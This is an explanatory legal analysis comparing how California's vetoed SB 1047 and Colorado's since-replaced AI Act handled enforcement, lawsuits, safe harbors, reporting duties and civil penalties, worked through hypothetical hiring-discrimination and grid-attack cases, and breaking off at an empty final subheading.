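# Enforcement, safe harbors and voluntary standards in California's SB 1047 and the Colorado AI Act

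## The two bills and the legal terms needed to compare them

In 2024, when Congress had passed no general law on artificial intelligence, the legislatures of California and Colorado each passed a wide-ranging AI bill. California's SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes that the largest AI models might cause or help people to cause. Colorado's SB 24-205, commonly called the Colorado AI Act, dealt with discrimination when companies use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Although these subjects have little in common, legislators in both states had to decide who could take a company to court, what the company would pay if it broke the law, and whether it should get legal credit for following a recognized standard for managing AI risk. Neither bill took effect, because California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and Colorado's legislature replaced its act before companies had to comply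 with it.

### What each bill regulated

SB 1047 would have bound very few companies. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that further trained (fine-tuned) someone else's covered model would have counted as a developer only if it used roughly 3 × 10^25 operations or more and spent over $10 million doing so. A state agency would have had to reset the computing thresholds by 2027 and every year after that, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

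SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" for the outcomes it was meant to prevent. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The last category was other grave harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public chemistry textbook.

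The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care to keep covered models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm, or of "materially enabling" one. Before training began, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol, which it had to follow and publish with sensitive parts redacted. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if the risk remained unreasonable. Because the duty concerned risk, a developer could have violated the bill before anyone was hurt. Operators of very large computing clusters had lighter duties, mostly to find out who their customers were and whether they meant to train a covered model.

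The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to two kinds of company doing business in the state: developers, which build or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, which use one. It classified systems by their use and set no threshold of computing power or cost. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost or terms of these things. A system that only produced a score to help a human make such a decision was also high-risk if the score could change the outcome.

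The Colorado AI Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The term meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Developers owed this duty only for uses they had intended and contracted for. They also had to give deployers documentation about training data, known limitations and testing. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them, and give anyone who got an adverse decision a chance to appeal. A deployer with fewer than fifty employees could skip the program and the assessments if it met certain conditions, but it still owed reasonable care.

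Both legislatures used the phrase "reasonable care" without defining it. Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence law, and it means the precautions that a sensible person or company would take in the circumstances. It does not make a company liable for every bad result. The phrase would probably have been much easier to apply in Colorado. A judge deciding whether an employer took reasonable care with a hiring tool can look at how other employers test theirs and at decades of litigation over employment tests. Under California's bill, a judge considering a model that might help someone build a biological weapon would have had only a handful of companies to compare and possibly no past disasters to learn from.

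### From passage to repeal

- **May 17, 2024:** Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signs the Colorado AI Act. Its duties are to begin on February 1, 2026.
- **August 28–29, 2024:** The California Assembly passes SB 1047, and the Senate gives it final passage a day later.
- **September 29, 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a bill-tracking page.
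- **August 28, 2025:** Polis signs a bill that moves Colorado's start date to June 30, 2026. It was the only change to the AI law to survive that summer's special session, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation*.
- **May 14, 2026:** Polis signs SB 26-189, which repeals the 2024 provisions and puts narrower ones in their place. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

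Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. In Colorado, Polis and the technology industry pressed for changes from the day the act became law.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI was challenging Colorado's act in federal court, and the US Justice Department had joined on xAI's side. They argued that the act violated developers' right to free speech, in part because it restricted discrimination while allowing companies to use AI to increase diversity. On April 27 a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, put enforcement on hold. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order barred the state from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurred up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block the law. Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI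 and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, because the legislature might soon rewrite the act. Polis signed the replacement 17 days after the order.

Chung did not have to decide what the enforcement provisions meant, and no other judge ever applied them, so no court has resolved their ambiguities. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the Colorado AI Act "never implemented", and SB 1047 was never implemented either. Evidence about how either scheme would have worked therefore comes from the wording of the bills, the changes legislators made while drafting them, and experience with comparable laws.

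### The legal terms, in one example

Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees uses an AI tool to score job applications, and its recruiters interview only the top tenth. A 58-year-old applicant with the right experience hears nothing back. The tool turns out to score applicants over 50 lower than younger applicants with the same record. The Colorado AI Act would have classed the employer as a deployer, the firm that built the tool as a developer, and the rejection as a consequential decision.

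The applicant can sue the employer under the statute only if it gives her a *private right of action*, which is a person's right to sue over a violation without waiting for the state to act. Without one, she can complain to the state attorney general and hope that the office takes up the case. She may still have a claim under another law, such as the older statutes against age discrimination at work, but she would have to prove what that law requires.

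Suppose the attorney general sues and wins. The court might order the employer to pay a *civil penalty*, a sum that punishes the violation and normally goes to the state. Damages, by contrast, compensate the person harmed, so the employer could pay a large penalty without the applicant receiving anything. The court might also issue an *injunction*, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Here it could require the employer to stop using the tool until someone has tested it and fixed the scoring. An injunction can easily hurt a company more than the penalty if its business depends on an AI system.

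The side with the *burden of proof* loses if the evidence is not good enough. In most civil cases, the side that sues has this burden and must show that its version is more likely true than not. The attorney general would have to show that the employer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by proving that nobody at the company ever compared the tool's scores across age groups.

A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that a court accepts once certain facts are shown, unless the other side disproves it. Suppose the statute presumes that an employer used reasonable care if it carried out the required assessments and sent the required notices. Once the employer shows that it did both, the attorney general can still win by disproving reasonable care, for instance with emails showing that managers read about the age gap in their own assessment and decided to do nothing. The state had to prove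 carelessness even without the presumption. In practice, though, a general complaint about the employer's conduct is no longer enough, and the state needs evidence strong enough to overcome a record of compliance.

An *affirmative defense* differs from a presumption because it can succeed even if the employer broke the law. The employer argues that further facts excuse the violation, for example that its own staff discovered the skewed scores, corrected them, and otherwise ran a sound program for managing AI risk. It has to prove every one of these facts, and the defense fails if its evidence on any one is thin. With a presumption, by contrast, the dispute is over whether the employer was careless at all, and the state has to prove that it was.

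People often call both of these *safe harbors*, a loose name for any rule that fully or partly protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The name may mislead a company into thinking that nobody can sue it, when it only has a better starting position in one kind of lawsuit.

Under a *notice and cure* rule, the attorney general must warn the employer about a suspected violation and can sue only if the employer does not correct it within a set period. Until January 1, 2030, Colorado's 2026 law requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice before suing, if a cure seems possible. The employer in the example could wait for the state's letter and then fix the tool. If the law instead offered an affirmative defense that rewards companies for finding their own mistakes, the employer could lose that defense by waiting.

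### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The most important standard in this comparison is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST's FAQ, Congress directed the agency to develop a voluntary framework with industry and the public. The framework is meant for organizations of any size in any sector. It contains no penalties, and nobody has to adopt it unless another law or a contract requires it.

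Its core consists of four functions named govern, map, measure and manage. For the Denver employer, governing would mean deciding who answers for the hiring tool and writing policies for its use. Mapping would mean setting out what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring would mean testing the tool, and one of the outcomes listed for this function is that the organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Managing would mean responding to the problems, perhaps by retraining the tool or dropping it. A short NIST flyer (2025) gives hiring as the example of a use for which an organization might write a tailored version, or "profile", of the framework.

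The framework is deliberately loose. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organizations may apply only some of the categories. That flexibility makes sense for voluntary guidance that has to suit both a bank and a small software firm, but it is awkward in a statute that gives legal credit to companies "in compliance with" the framework, as one part of Colorado's act did, because two companies can both follow the framework in good faith and do quite different things. A company also cannot settle whether it complies by getting a certificate. According to Modulos, a vendor in the field, NIST does not certify organizations or products against the framework, and certificates that carry the framework's name come from private training courses.

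Organizations that want evidence to present usually turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems. An outside body can audit the organization and certify that it meets those requirements. The Denver employer could present a certificate in court as evidence of how it manages its AI systems, but the certificate would not establish that the hiring tool treats older applicants fairly.

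The NIST framework is also being revised. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change. The revision could have changed Colorado's benchmark too, because legislators had tied their anti-discrimination law to the "latest version" of the framework. Colorado's act named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. SB 1047 named neither, and only required developers to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST and other reputable standard-setting bodies.

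## Who could take a company to court

Both states' legislators chose the attorney general, the elected head of the state's legal department, to sue companies. Colorado's legislators specified that nobody else could sue under the law. California's did not, although people often describe the attorney general's power under SB 1047 as exclusive. The difference would have mattered little to someone who wanted to sue directly under either law, but it could have mattered a good deal to someone who wanted to use a violation in another kind of lawsuit.

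### The enforcement clauses

Section 6-1-1706 of Colorado's statutes, as published by FindLaw, gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce the AI act "notwithstanding section 6-1-103". Section 6-1-103 normally makes the attorney general and district attorneys, who are Colorado's local prosecutors, jointly responsible for enforcing the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which included the AI act. The cross-reference therefore prevented district attorneys from enforcing the AI act.

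Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), published three months after the governor signed the act, wrongly listed district attorneys as enforcers. The error was probably left over from April, when the staff used nearly the same sentence to describe the introduced bill, which did give district attorneys a role.

Subsection (6) of section 6-1-1706 ruled out the Colorado AI Act as the basis for a private right of action, whether the plaintiff complained of a violation of the act itself "or any other law". Without that subsection, a rejected job applicant might have been able to sue. A violation of the act counted as a deceptive trade practice, and a legal commentary from IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, points out that section 6-1-113 of the Consumer Protection Act provides for a civil action against anyone who engages in one.

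SB 1047 had a much looser clause. Under section 22606 of the California Legislature's final text, the attorney general "may bring a civil action" for a violation, and nothing in the enforcement provisions made that power exclusive or barred private suits. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, used similarly permissive language at a 2024 hearing transcribed by CalMatters, telling colleagues that the attorney general "can hold the developer accountable". People who call the power exclusive are probably inferring this because the final text named no other enforcer of the safety duties.

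| | Colorado AI Act | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | "Exclusive authority" to enforce | "May bring a civil action" |
| Local prosecutors | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Suits by injured people | Barred under the act | Not mentioned |
| Employees who report problems | No special right to sue | Could ask a court for an injunction |
| Claims under other laws | Preserved, without the act's presumption or defense | Preserved |

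The only private people SB 1047 expressly allowed to go to court were employees, who could seek an injunction. Section 22607 prohibited a developer from stopping employees who wanted to take safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Under section 22607(b), an employee harmed by a violation could seek a temporary or preliminary injunction, for example to get a job back while the dispute went on, but could not sue over the unsafe model. (The clause refers to violations of "this subdivision", although the prohibitions are in subdivision (a). A court would surely have treated this as a drafting error.)

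SB 1047 did not expressly bar private lawsuits, but that alone would not have created a right to sue. California courts allow private suits under a statute only when they find that legislators intended them, and SB 1047 offers little sign of that. Legislators listed what the attorney general could recover and gave employees one narrow remedy, so a judge would probably have concluded that they meant to stop there. Legislators can write a broader clause when they want one. According to a California Senate analysis, a 2025 bill on automated decisions at work would have let any worker who suffered a violation sue.

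Section 22606(c) of SB 1047, however, is weak evidence that customers had some claims of their own. It voided contract terms that waived liability for a violation of the bill, and a customer cannot waive the attorney general's claims. But it also stopped developers from shifting liability onto customers, which would have been useful even if only the attorney general could sue.

### A rejected applicant in Colorado

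Section 6-1-1706 gave the 58-year-old applicant in Denver no way to make the attorney general take up her complaint. Her better option would have been an older law, either the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act or the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, both of which let applicants sue once they have taken the complaint to a civil rights agency. Subsection (5) of section 6-1-1706 did not affect such claims. It also confined the AI act's rebuttable presumption and affirmative defense to cases that the attorney general brought, so an employer that had done all the required assessments would have had neither advantage against her. The presumption would have suited her case poorly anyway, because a discrimination case depends mostly on the employer's motives or on the effect of its hiring practices, and a careful employer can still lose.

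Suppose instead that the employer never carried out an impact assessment, and she sued for negligence on the ground that a careful employer would have obeyed the AI act. Subsection (5) preserved every claim available under other law, but subsection (6) provided that the AI act could not be the basis for a private suit over a violation of any other law. The most natural way to reconcile them is to read them as barring only claims that depended on a violation of the AI act. Her negligence claim would have failed on that reading, though no court ever had to decide how to read the two subsections together.

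The AI act could still have helped her by providing evidence. Rejected applicants often don't know that software scored them, but the act would have required the employer to tell her. Her lawyers could then have requested the yearly impact assessments during the discrimination case, and subsection (6) did not prevent them from showing those documents to a jury. A record that the employer knew about the age gap would have helped her more than a right to sue over a missing form.

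### A cyberattack victim in California

For California, suppose that criminals use precise instructions from a covered model to attack the Central Valley's electricity grid. The power stays off for four days, and the damage passes $500 million, which makes the attack a critical harm. A woman suffers lasting injuries when her home ventilator stops. A cannery loses a warehouse of refrigerated fruit. It later emerges that the developer skipped a cyberattack test that its own safety and security protocol required.

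The attorney general could have sued the developer for damages as well as penalties. It is unclear whether the woman or the cannery would have received any of the money. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's June version, described damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final text listed only "monetary damages" and named no recipient. Neither victim could have required the attorney general to sue.

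#### Negligence

Both victims could have sued for negligence without relying on SB 1047. Section 22608 made the bill's duties "cumulative" with duties under other law and did not limit existing rights or remedies. Section 22606(e) also preserved other laws. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the bill's April hearing, listed Civil Code section 1714 among the existing laws relevant to the bill. That section, the general negligence statute, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

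The same analysis contains a good clue that the bill's drafters expected private suits. The March version would have required a new state office to draft sample jury instructions for suits over injuries caused by a covered model's dangerous capabilities. The drafters would have had little reason to include this if they expected courts to dismiss such suits. By June the instructions were for a vaguer category, "actions involving violations related to developers", and legislators later removed the office, so this is weaker evidence about the final text. Legislators did keep the clauses preserving other law.

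SB 1047 might also have made a negligence case easier to prove. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. A cyberattack on the grid is clearly the kind of harm SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The defendant can still rebut the presumption.

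The presumption would have added almost nothing if the only violation was a failure to take reasonable care, because the victims would have had to prove carelessness with or without it. It would have helped more if a developer broke one of the bill's specific rules. The developer in the example broke the rule that required developers to implement their safety protocols as written.

A harder question is whether an AI developer owes any duty of care to strangers whom a criminal hurts using its model. Courts have generally found a duty of care on other grounds first, then used section 669 to decide how careful the defendant had to be. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed SB 1047, argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm", in comments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. The victims' lawyers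 could have replied that the bill prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "materially enabling" a catastrophe, which shows that legislators had considered that someone else might carry out the attack.

The victims would also have had to show that the model made a difference, since capable criminals might have managed without it. SB 1047 would have helped them by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make their models' actions, and any resulting critical harms, traceable to the models. Developers would also have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The victims' lawyers could have asked for both kinds of evidence.

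Negligence law normally allows compensation for losses like the woman's injuries and the cannery's spoiled fruit. A shop whose only loss was four days of sales would probably have recovered nothing, because California courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

#### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, and a plaintiff can base a claim under it on the violation of almost any other law, even one that provides no private right of action. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed bank customers to base such a claim on a federal disclosure statute, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that statute. A clause as explicit as Colorado's subsection (6) might have blocked such claims. SB 1047 had no such clause, so a violation of the bill could probably have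 supported one.

The claim would have done little for the grid attack's victims. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and can get an injunction or the return of money the defendant took, but not damages. The cannery never paid the developer anything, so at most it could have obtained an order requiring the developer to run the missing test. Because a plaintiff must already have suffered a loss, the law would also have been hard to use before a disaster, when SB 1047's preventive duties mattered most. A more likely plaintiff might have been a rival AI company that did the required testing and lost contracts to a developer that did not.

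The Unfair Competition Law also allows district attorneys and some city attorneys to sue on the public's behalf, without proving a loss of their own. San Francisco's city attorney could perhaps have used it against a developer that violated SB 1047, even if the state attorney general disagreed. The words "exclusive authority" in Colorado's act were meant to prevent local prosecutors from enforcing it. The absence of "exclusive" from SB 1047 would probably have made the most practical difference here, since California could have had several public enforcers while Colorado had one.

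### Should injured people have been able to sue?

Business groups have long objected to private rights of action on the ground that they reward weak cases. In its annual report on legislation, the state chamber of commerce complained that a private right of action in a pesticide bill "created incentives for frivolous lawsuits" (CalChamber, 2024). It went from opposed to neutral once legislators removed the right. The same worry applies to AI laws. An employer that rejects ten thousand applicants a year could be sued by any of them, and it may find it cheaper to settle a weak claim than to explain its software to a jury.

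Consistency is another argument for a single enforcer. An industry coalition that included the Association of National Advertisers told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 would cause confusion about which standards applied. The coalition was objecting to differences between state and federal rules, not discussing private suits, but its reasoning also supports having one public enforcer when a law depends on a phrase as open as "reasonable care". Private plaintiffs could bring the same question before many trial judges and get different answers for years. A single office can choose cases that help clarify the law, and Colorado's attorney general could also write rules to explain it.

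The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that individual Coloradans could not hold companies accountable in court for violating their rights. EPIC was writing about the 2026 replacement, which kept the attorney general's exclusive authority, but its objection applies equally to the 2024 act. If the attorney general decides that a case is too small, too expensive or politically awkward, the person harmed, such as someone who lost a job, has no other way to enforce the statute.

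The order that paused Colorado's enforcement during xAI's lawsuit showed the risk of relying on a single enforcer. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), a fiscal note on the replacement bill, the order also covered any legislation that amended the act, and it was to last until the attorney general had finished writing rules and the court had ruled. The order bound only the attorney general, but it stopped enforcement altogether because nobody else had the power to enforce the act. If private individuals had been able to sue, xAI would have had to raise its constitutional objections in their cases too.

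The argument for a single enforcer seems stronger for SB 1047 than for the Colorado AI Act. California's bill covered a handful of developers, and much of the evidence would have been technical and sensitive. A developer could also have violated the bill before anyone was hurt, when there would have been no victim to sue. Discrimination by hiring or lending software is scattered across thousands of companies, and the people turned down are often best placed to notice it, which is why older discrimination statutes rely heavily on private suits. Colorado therefore barred private suits more strictly than California did, even though they would have been more useful in Colorado. Applicants' rights under those older statutes make up for some of this.

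### Staff and money

Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the attorney general to enforce the act with no extra money and only a "minimal" increase in work. The office would rank complaints about AI alongside its other consumer complaints and investigate what it could with its existing staff. The analysts also assumed that companies would obey the law and that the courts would see few new cases. The assumption about compliance is shaky, because companies obey partly out of fear of enforcement and have less reason to fear an office with no new staff.

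Colorado's Judicial Department made the only large request for money, asking for $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time staff for the first year. It asked mostly because it thought the act might apply to the computer systems its probation officers used, not because of lawsuits against companies. The analysts thought the department was reading the act too broadly and included none of the money. The department eventually got half a post in 2025. As of that September, no other agency had received dedicated funding for the act, according to the *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025).

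The budget for the replacement law was only slightly larger. As of early May 2026, the bill gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to consult the public and write rules, enough to employ one assistant attorney general at 40% time for a year. Colorado Legislative Council Staff again expected the department to handle enforcement with its existing resources.

The best guide to the cost of enforcement in California comes from estimates for later bills. The California Legislature's 2025 analysis of SB 53, a bill on frontier AI, estimated that it would probably cost the state Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, in the low millions of dollars a year. The Legislature also reported an expected cost of $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that for SB 69, which would have required the department to set up an AI program with its own legal and technical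 staff. That program would have dealt with AI in general, so the figure is probably too high for SB 1047 alone, but the department evidently thought it would need specialists.

SB 1047 would have reduced the burden on the state in some ways. Developers would have paid outside auditors to check their compliance every year, and the attorney general could have recovered legal costs after winning a case. But legislators removed the specialist office that, in the March version, would have advised the attorney general on possible violations. Without that office, the attorney general would have had to hire or borrow people who could judge whether a developer's tests were any good.

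## What the attorney general could learn, and what a violation would cost

SB 1047 would have regularly given California's attorney general documents about a few companies. Colorado's attorney general was responsible for far more companies, but would have received much less from each and would have had to ask for most of the useful records. The penalties differed even more, with California's maximum depending on what a model cost to train and Colorado's mostly on how many people a violation affected.

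### What California developers had to send

Suppose the developer that skipped the cyberattack test spent $200 million training its model. Under section 22603 of the California Legislature's final text, it had to send the attorney general a redacted copy of its safety and security protocol before training began. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. A detailed plan for testing whether a model can attack a power grid is an obvious thing to redact, so the attorney general's staff would probably have had to request the full version. The developer had to provide it, but the bill set no deadline.

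Within 30 days of first releasing the model, and every year while it stayed in use, the developer also had to submit a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess which critical harms the model might cause and how likely the protocol was to fail to prevent them. The officer also had to describe how they had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed. This description would have helped an investigator, because an officer who had never looked at the test results could not have hidden that without lying.

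The yearly outside audit might have exposed the missing test. The auditor would have had to list any violations it found. The attorney general would have received a redacted report and could have asked for the rest. But an audit could easily have come months after the release.

An employee might have spoken up sooner. The whistleblower protections covered employees who had reasonable cause to think a model was dangerous, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and nobody had broken any law. The attorney general could then publish the complaint, or a summary of it, after removing confidential or dangerous details. Developers also had to run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, keep its records for seven years, and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors not implicated in the complaint. If an engineer had complained internally about the skipped test,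 those records could have shown that senior people knew.

The shortest deadline was for safety incidents, which developers had to report within 72 hours. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, such as theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a critical failure of the controls on it. The attorney general would therefore have heard about near misses as well as disasters. The 72 hours started once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened, so the developer could not wait to finish its own investigation.

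SB 1047 required developers to keep detailed test results, but no clause required them to give the results to the attorney general, who might have needed a subpoena to get them. Operators of computing clusters had to provide records of their customer checks on request. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* interprets this as covering the steps an operator took, but not the customer records themselves.

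### What Colorado companies had to report

The signed Colorado act, *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), required the Denver employer to publish a statement on its website about the kinds of high-risk systems it used and how it managed the risk of discrimination, but did not require a yearly filing. The attorney general's staff could have learned from these statements which companies were scoring job applicants, but little about whether the scores were fair.

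If the employer discovered that its tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. The firm that built the tool had to notify the attorney general and every other company it knew to be using the tool if its own testing showed that the tool had probably caused discrimination, or if an employer sent it a credible report. One employer's report could therefore have alerted dozens of others to the same flaw.

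The act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact, so an employer that sent one of these notices would have come close to admitting that it had broken the law. Its lawyers would have had a strong reason to call the age gap a statistical pattern that needed more study. The yearly reviews would have made it harder to avoid finding the gap, but the act left the employer to decide whether it had "discovered" discrimination.

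Sections 6-1-1702 and 6-1-1703 let the attorney general demand records without waiting for a notice, including a developer's documentation and a deployer's risk management policy and impact assessments. The company had 90 days to respond. If the employer took the full 90 days to report the age gap and another 90 to answer a demand that followed, the attorney general would have first read its impact assessment about six months after the employer found the gap. Deployers that qualified for the small-business exemption might have had no policy or assessment to hand over, though they still had to report discrimination they discovered.

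A company could leave trade secrets out of a notice, but it could not withhold them when the attorney general demanded documents. It could only label the material as secret. The act exempted documents obtained through a demand from public records requests, but not the 90-day notices. A rejected applicant might therefore have been able to request the employer's notice, unless another exemption applied.

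The Colorado AI Act had no whistleblower provisions, but the attorney general could have used the Consumer Protection Act's general powers to issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath. Those powers would have helped most against companies that had ignored the AI Act and written nothing down.

### Remedies under SB 1047

Under section 22606, the attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For the $200 million model, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The formula used average cloud-computing prices at the time of training, so a developer with its own chips could not have lowered the figure by showing that it paid less.

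Most covered models had to cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would usually have been over $10 million. It might have been much lower for a company that fine-tuned someone else's model, because the bill did not settle whether the original training counted too. If only the fine-tuning counted, the maximum for a $12 million project would have been $1.2 million.

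The California Legislature also left it unclear how to count violations, so a developer that neglected five duties at once might have committed one violation or five. The bill did not specify whether a "subsequent" violation had to involve the same model. If a violation involving a different model counted, a developer penalized over the $200 million model could have faced up to $300 million over a later model that cost $1 billion.

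The percentage penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". Legislators added this condition after industry objections. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so one injury could have been enough. To prove that the violation caused harm in the grid attack, the attorney general would have had to show that the skipped test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have acted on it.

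Damages could easily have exceeded the penalty. The attack in the example did more than $500 million of damage, so a $20 million penalty would be less than 4% of that. The attorney general could also have sought punitive damages under section 3294 of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Forgetting a test would not have met that standard, but an executive's hiding a failed test might have. Putting the model in a subsidiary with few assets would not reliably have protected a developer, because a court could have made affiliated companies pay if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability.

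#### If nobody had been harmed

Suppose instead that the attorney general learned about the skipped test from the audit report, before any attack. If somebody then ran the test and found that the released model could plan an attack on the grid, the state could have argued that the threat was imminent. Skipping the test would probably not have been enough for a penalty on its own.

The attorney general could still have asked for an injunction, perhaps an order to take the model offline until the developer ran the test. A month offline might have cost the developer more than $20 million. An injunction would have done much less if the developer had already published the model's weights, because it could not have shut down other people's copies. The attorney general could also have asked for a declaration of what the law required.

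The condition also applied to penalties for paperwork violations. A developer that reported the theft of its model three months late would have owed no percentage penalty unless the delay caused harm or created an imminent threat. The state might have sued under the Unfair Competition Law, but that law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so a few missed filings would have produced a trivial sum.

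Oddly, companies with much lighter duties could have owed penalties without harming anyone. A computing-cluster operator that failed to check a customer's identity faced up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. A developer that retaliated against a whistleblower faced the Labor Code's penalty of up to $10,000. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also lists $50,000 for whistleblower violations, but the bill refers to the Labor Code amount.

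The auditor penalties contained a drafting error. Section 22606 singled out auditors who violated paragraph (6) of section 22603(e), but that paragraph required developers to publish the audit report. The ban on auditors' knowing misrepresentations was in paragraph (7). The drafters probably added a paragraph and forgot to update the reference. The error would have mattered little, since auditors were also liable for intentionally or recklessly violating any other part of section 22603(e), and knowingly lying in a report is intentional. A second error could have caused more trouble, because the $50,000 maximum for a first violation was tied only to the section on computing clusters. An auditor could have argued that the bill set no penalty for its first offense.

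### Colorado's penalties

The Colorado AI Act contained no dollar amounts. It made a violation an unfair trade practice, so the penalty came from section 6-1-112 of the Consumer Protection Act. FindLaw's version of that section sets a maximum of $20,000 per violation and counts violations separately for "each consumer or transaction involved". A newer version on CounselStack, a legal database, keeps both rules but adds an exception. If the hiring tool unfairly marked down 400 applicants and each counted as a separate violation, the employer could have owed up to $8 million.

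The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* (2019), a summary of amendments to the older law, records that legislators raised the maximum penalty per violation from $2,000 to $20,000. According to the Colorado Attorney General, they also removed a $500,000 cap on any related series of violations. Under the old rules, the employer would have owed at most $500,000 for the same 400 applicants.

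The Consumer Protection Act raises the maximum penalty to $50,000 for a violation against an elderly person, defined as someone aged 60 or over. The 58-year-old applicant would not have qualified. But a tool that disfavors older applicants will often harm people over 60, and if 100 of the 400 were that old, the maximum total penalty would have been $11 million.

#### Who counts as a consumer involved

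The leading case on how to count violations is the Colorado Court of Appeals' *State Ex Rel. Woodard v. May Dept. Stores Co* (1992). The state had sued the department-store chain May D&F for advertising discounts from "original" prices at which it expected to sell almost nothing. The chain offered one mattress, which cost it $190, at $700 for ten days, then cut the price to $360 and advertised it as a bargain.

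The state argued that every copy of a newspaper containing a misleading advertisement was a violation, so 500,000 copies meant 500,000 violations. The judges rejected this argument and held that a consumer was "involved" only after seeing the misleading information and then buying the item or doing something else in response. They counted each advertisement as one transaction per media outlet per day. The Colorado Supreme Court upheld this interpretation in *May Dept. Stores Co. v. State ex rel. Woodard* (1993).

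Each of the 400 applicants would very likely have counted under that test, because they applied for a job and the employer used the tool to make a decision about them. Other violations would have been harder to count. If the employer had scored 10,000 applicants and told none of them about the AI, it arguably would have violated the notice rule 10,000 times, for a maximum penalty of $200 million. If it had never written a risk management policy, a judge might have found one violation, or one for every applicant the tool scored.

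Judges can impose less than the maximum. In the May D&F case, the trial judge ordered the chain to pay only $8,000, or $2,000 for each of four customers who testified, although the state argued that it had proved more than 16,000 sales. The Colorado Court of Appeals sent the amount back for reconsideration and told the trial court to consider the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the company's ability to pay, and the need to take away what it gained. The appeals court also accepted that the chain's refund policy and its hiring of a consumer affairs director could count in its favor. By the same logic, an employer's efforts to test and fix its tool could have reduced a penalty under the AI act even if they did not prevent one.

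#### Penalties without proof of harm

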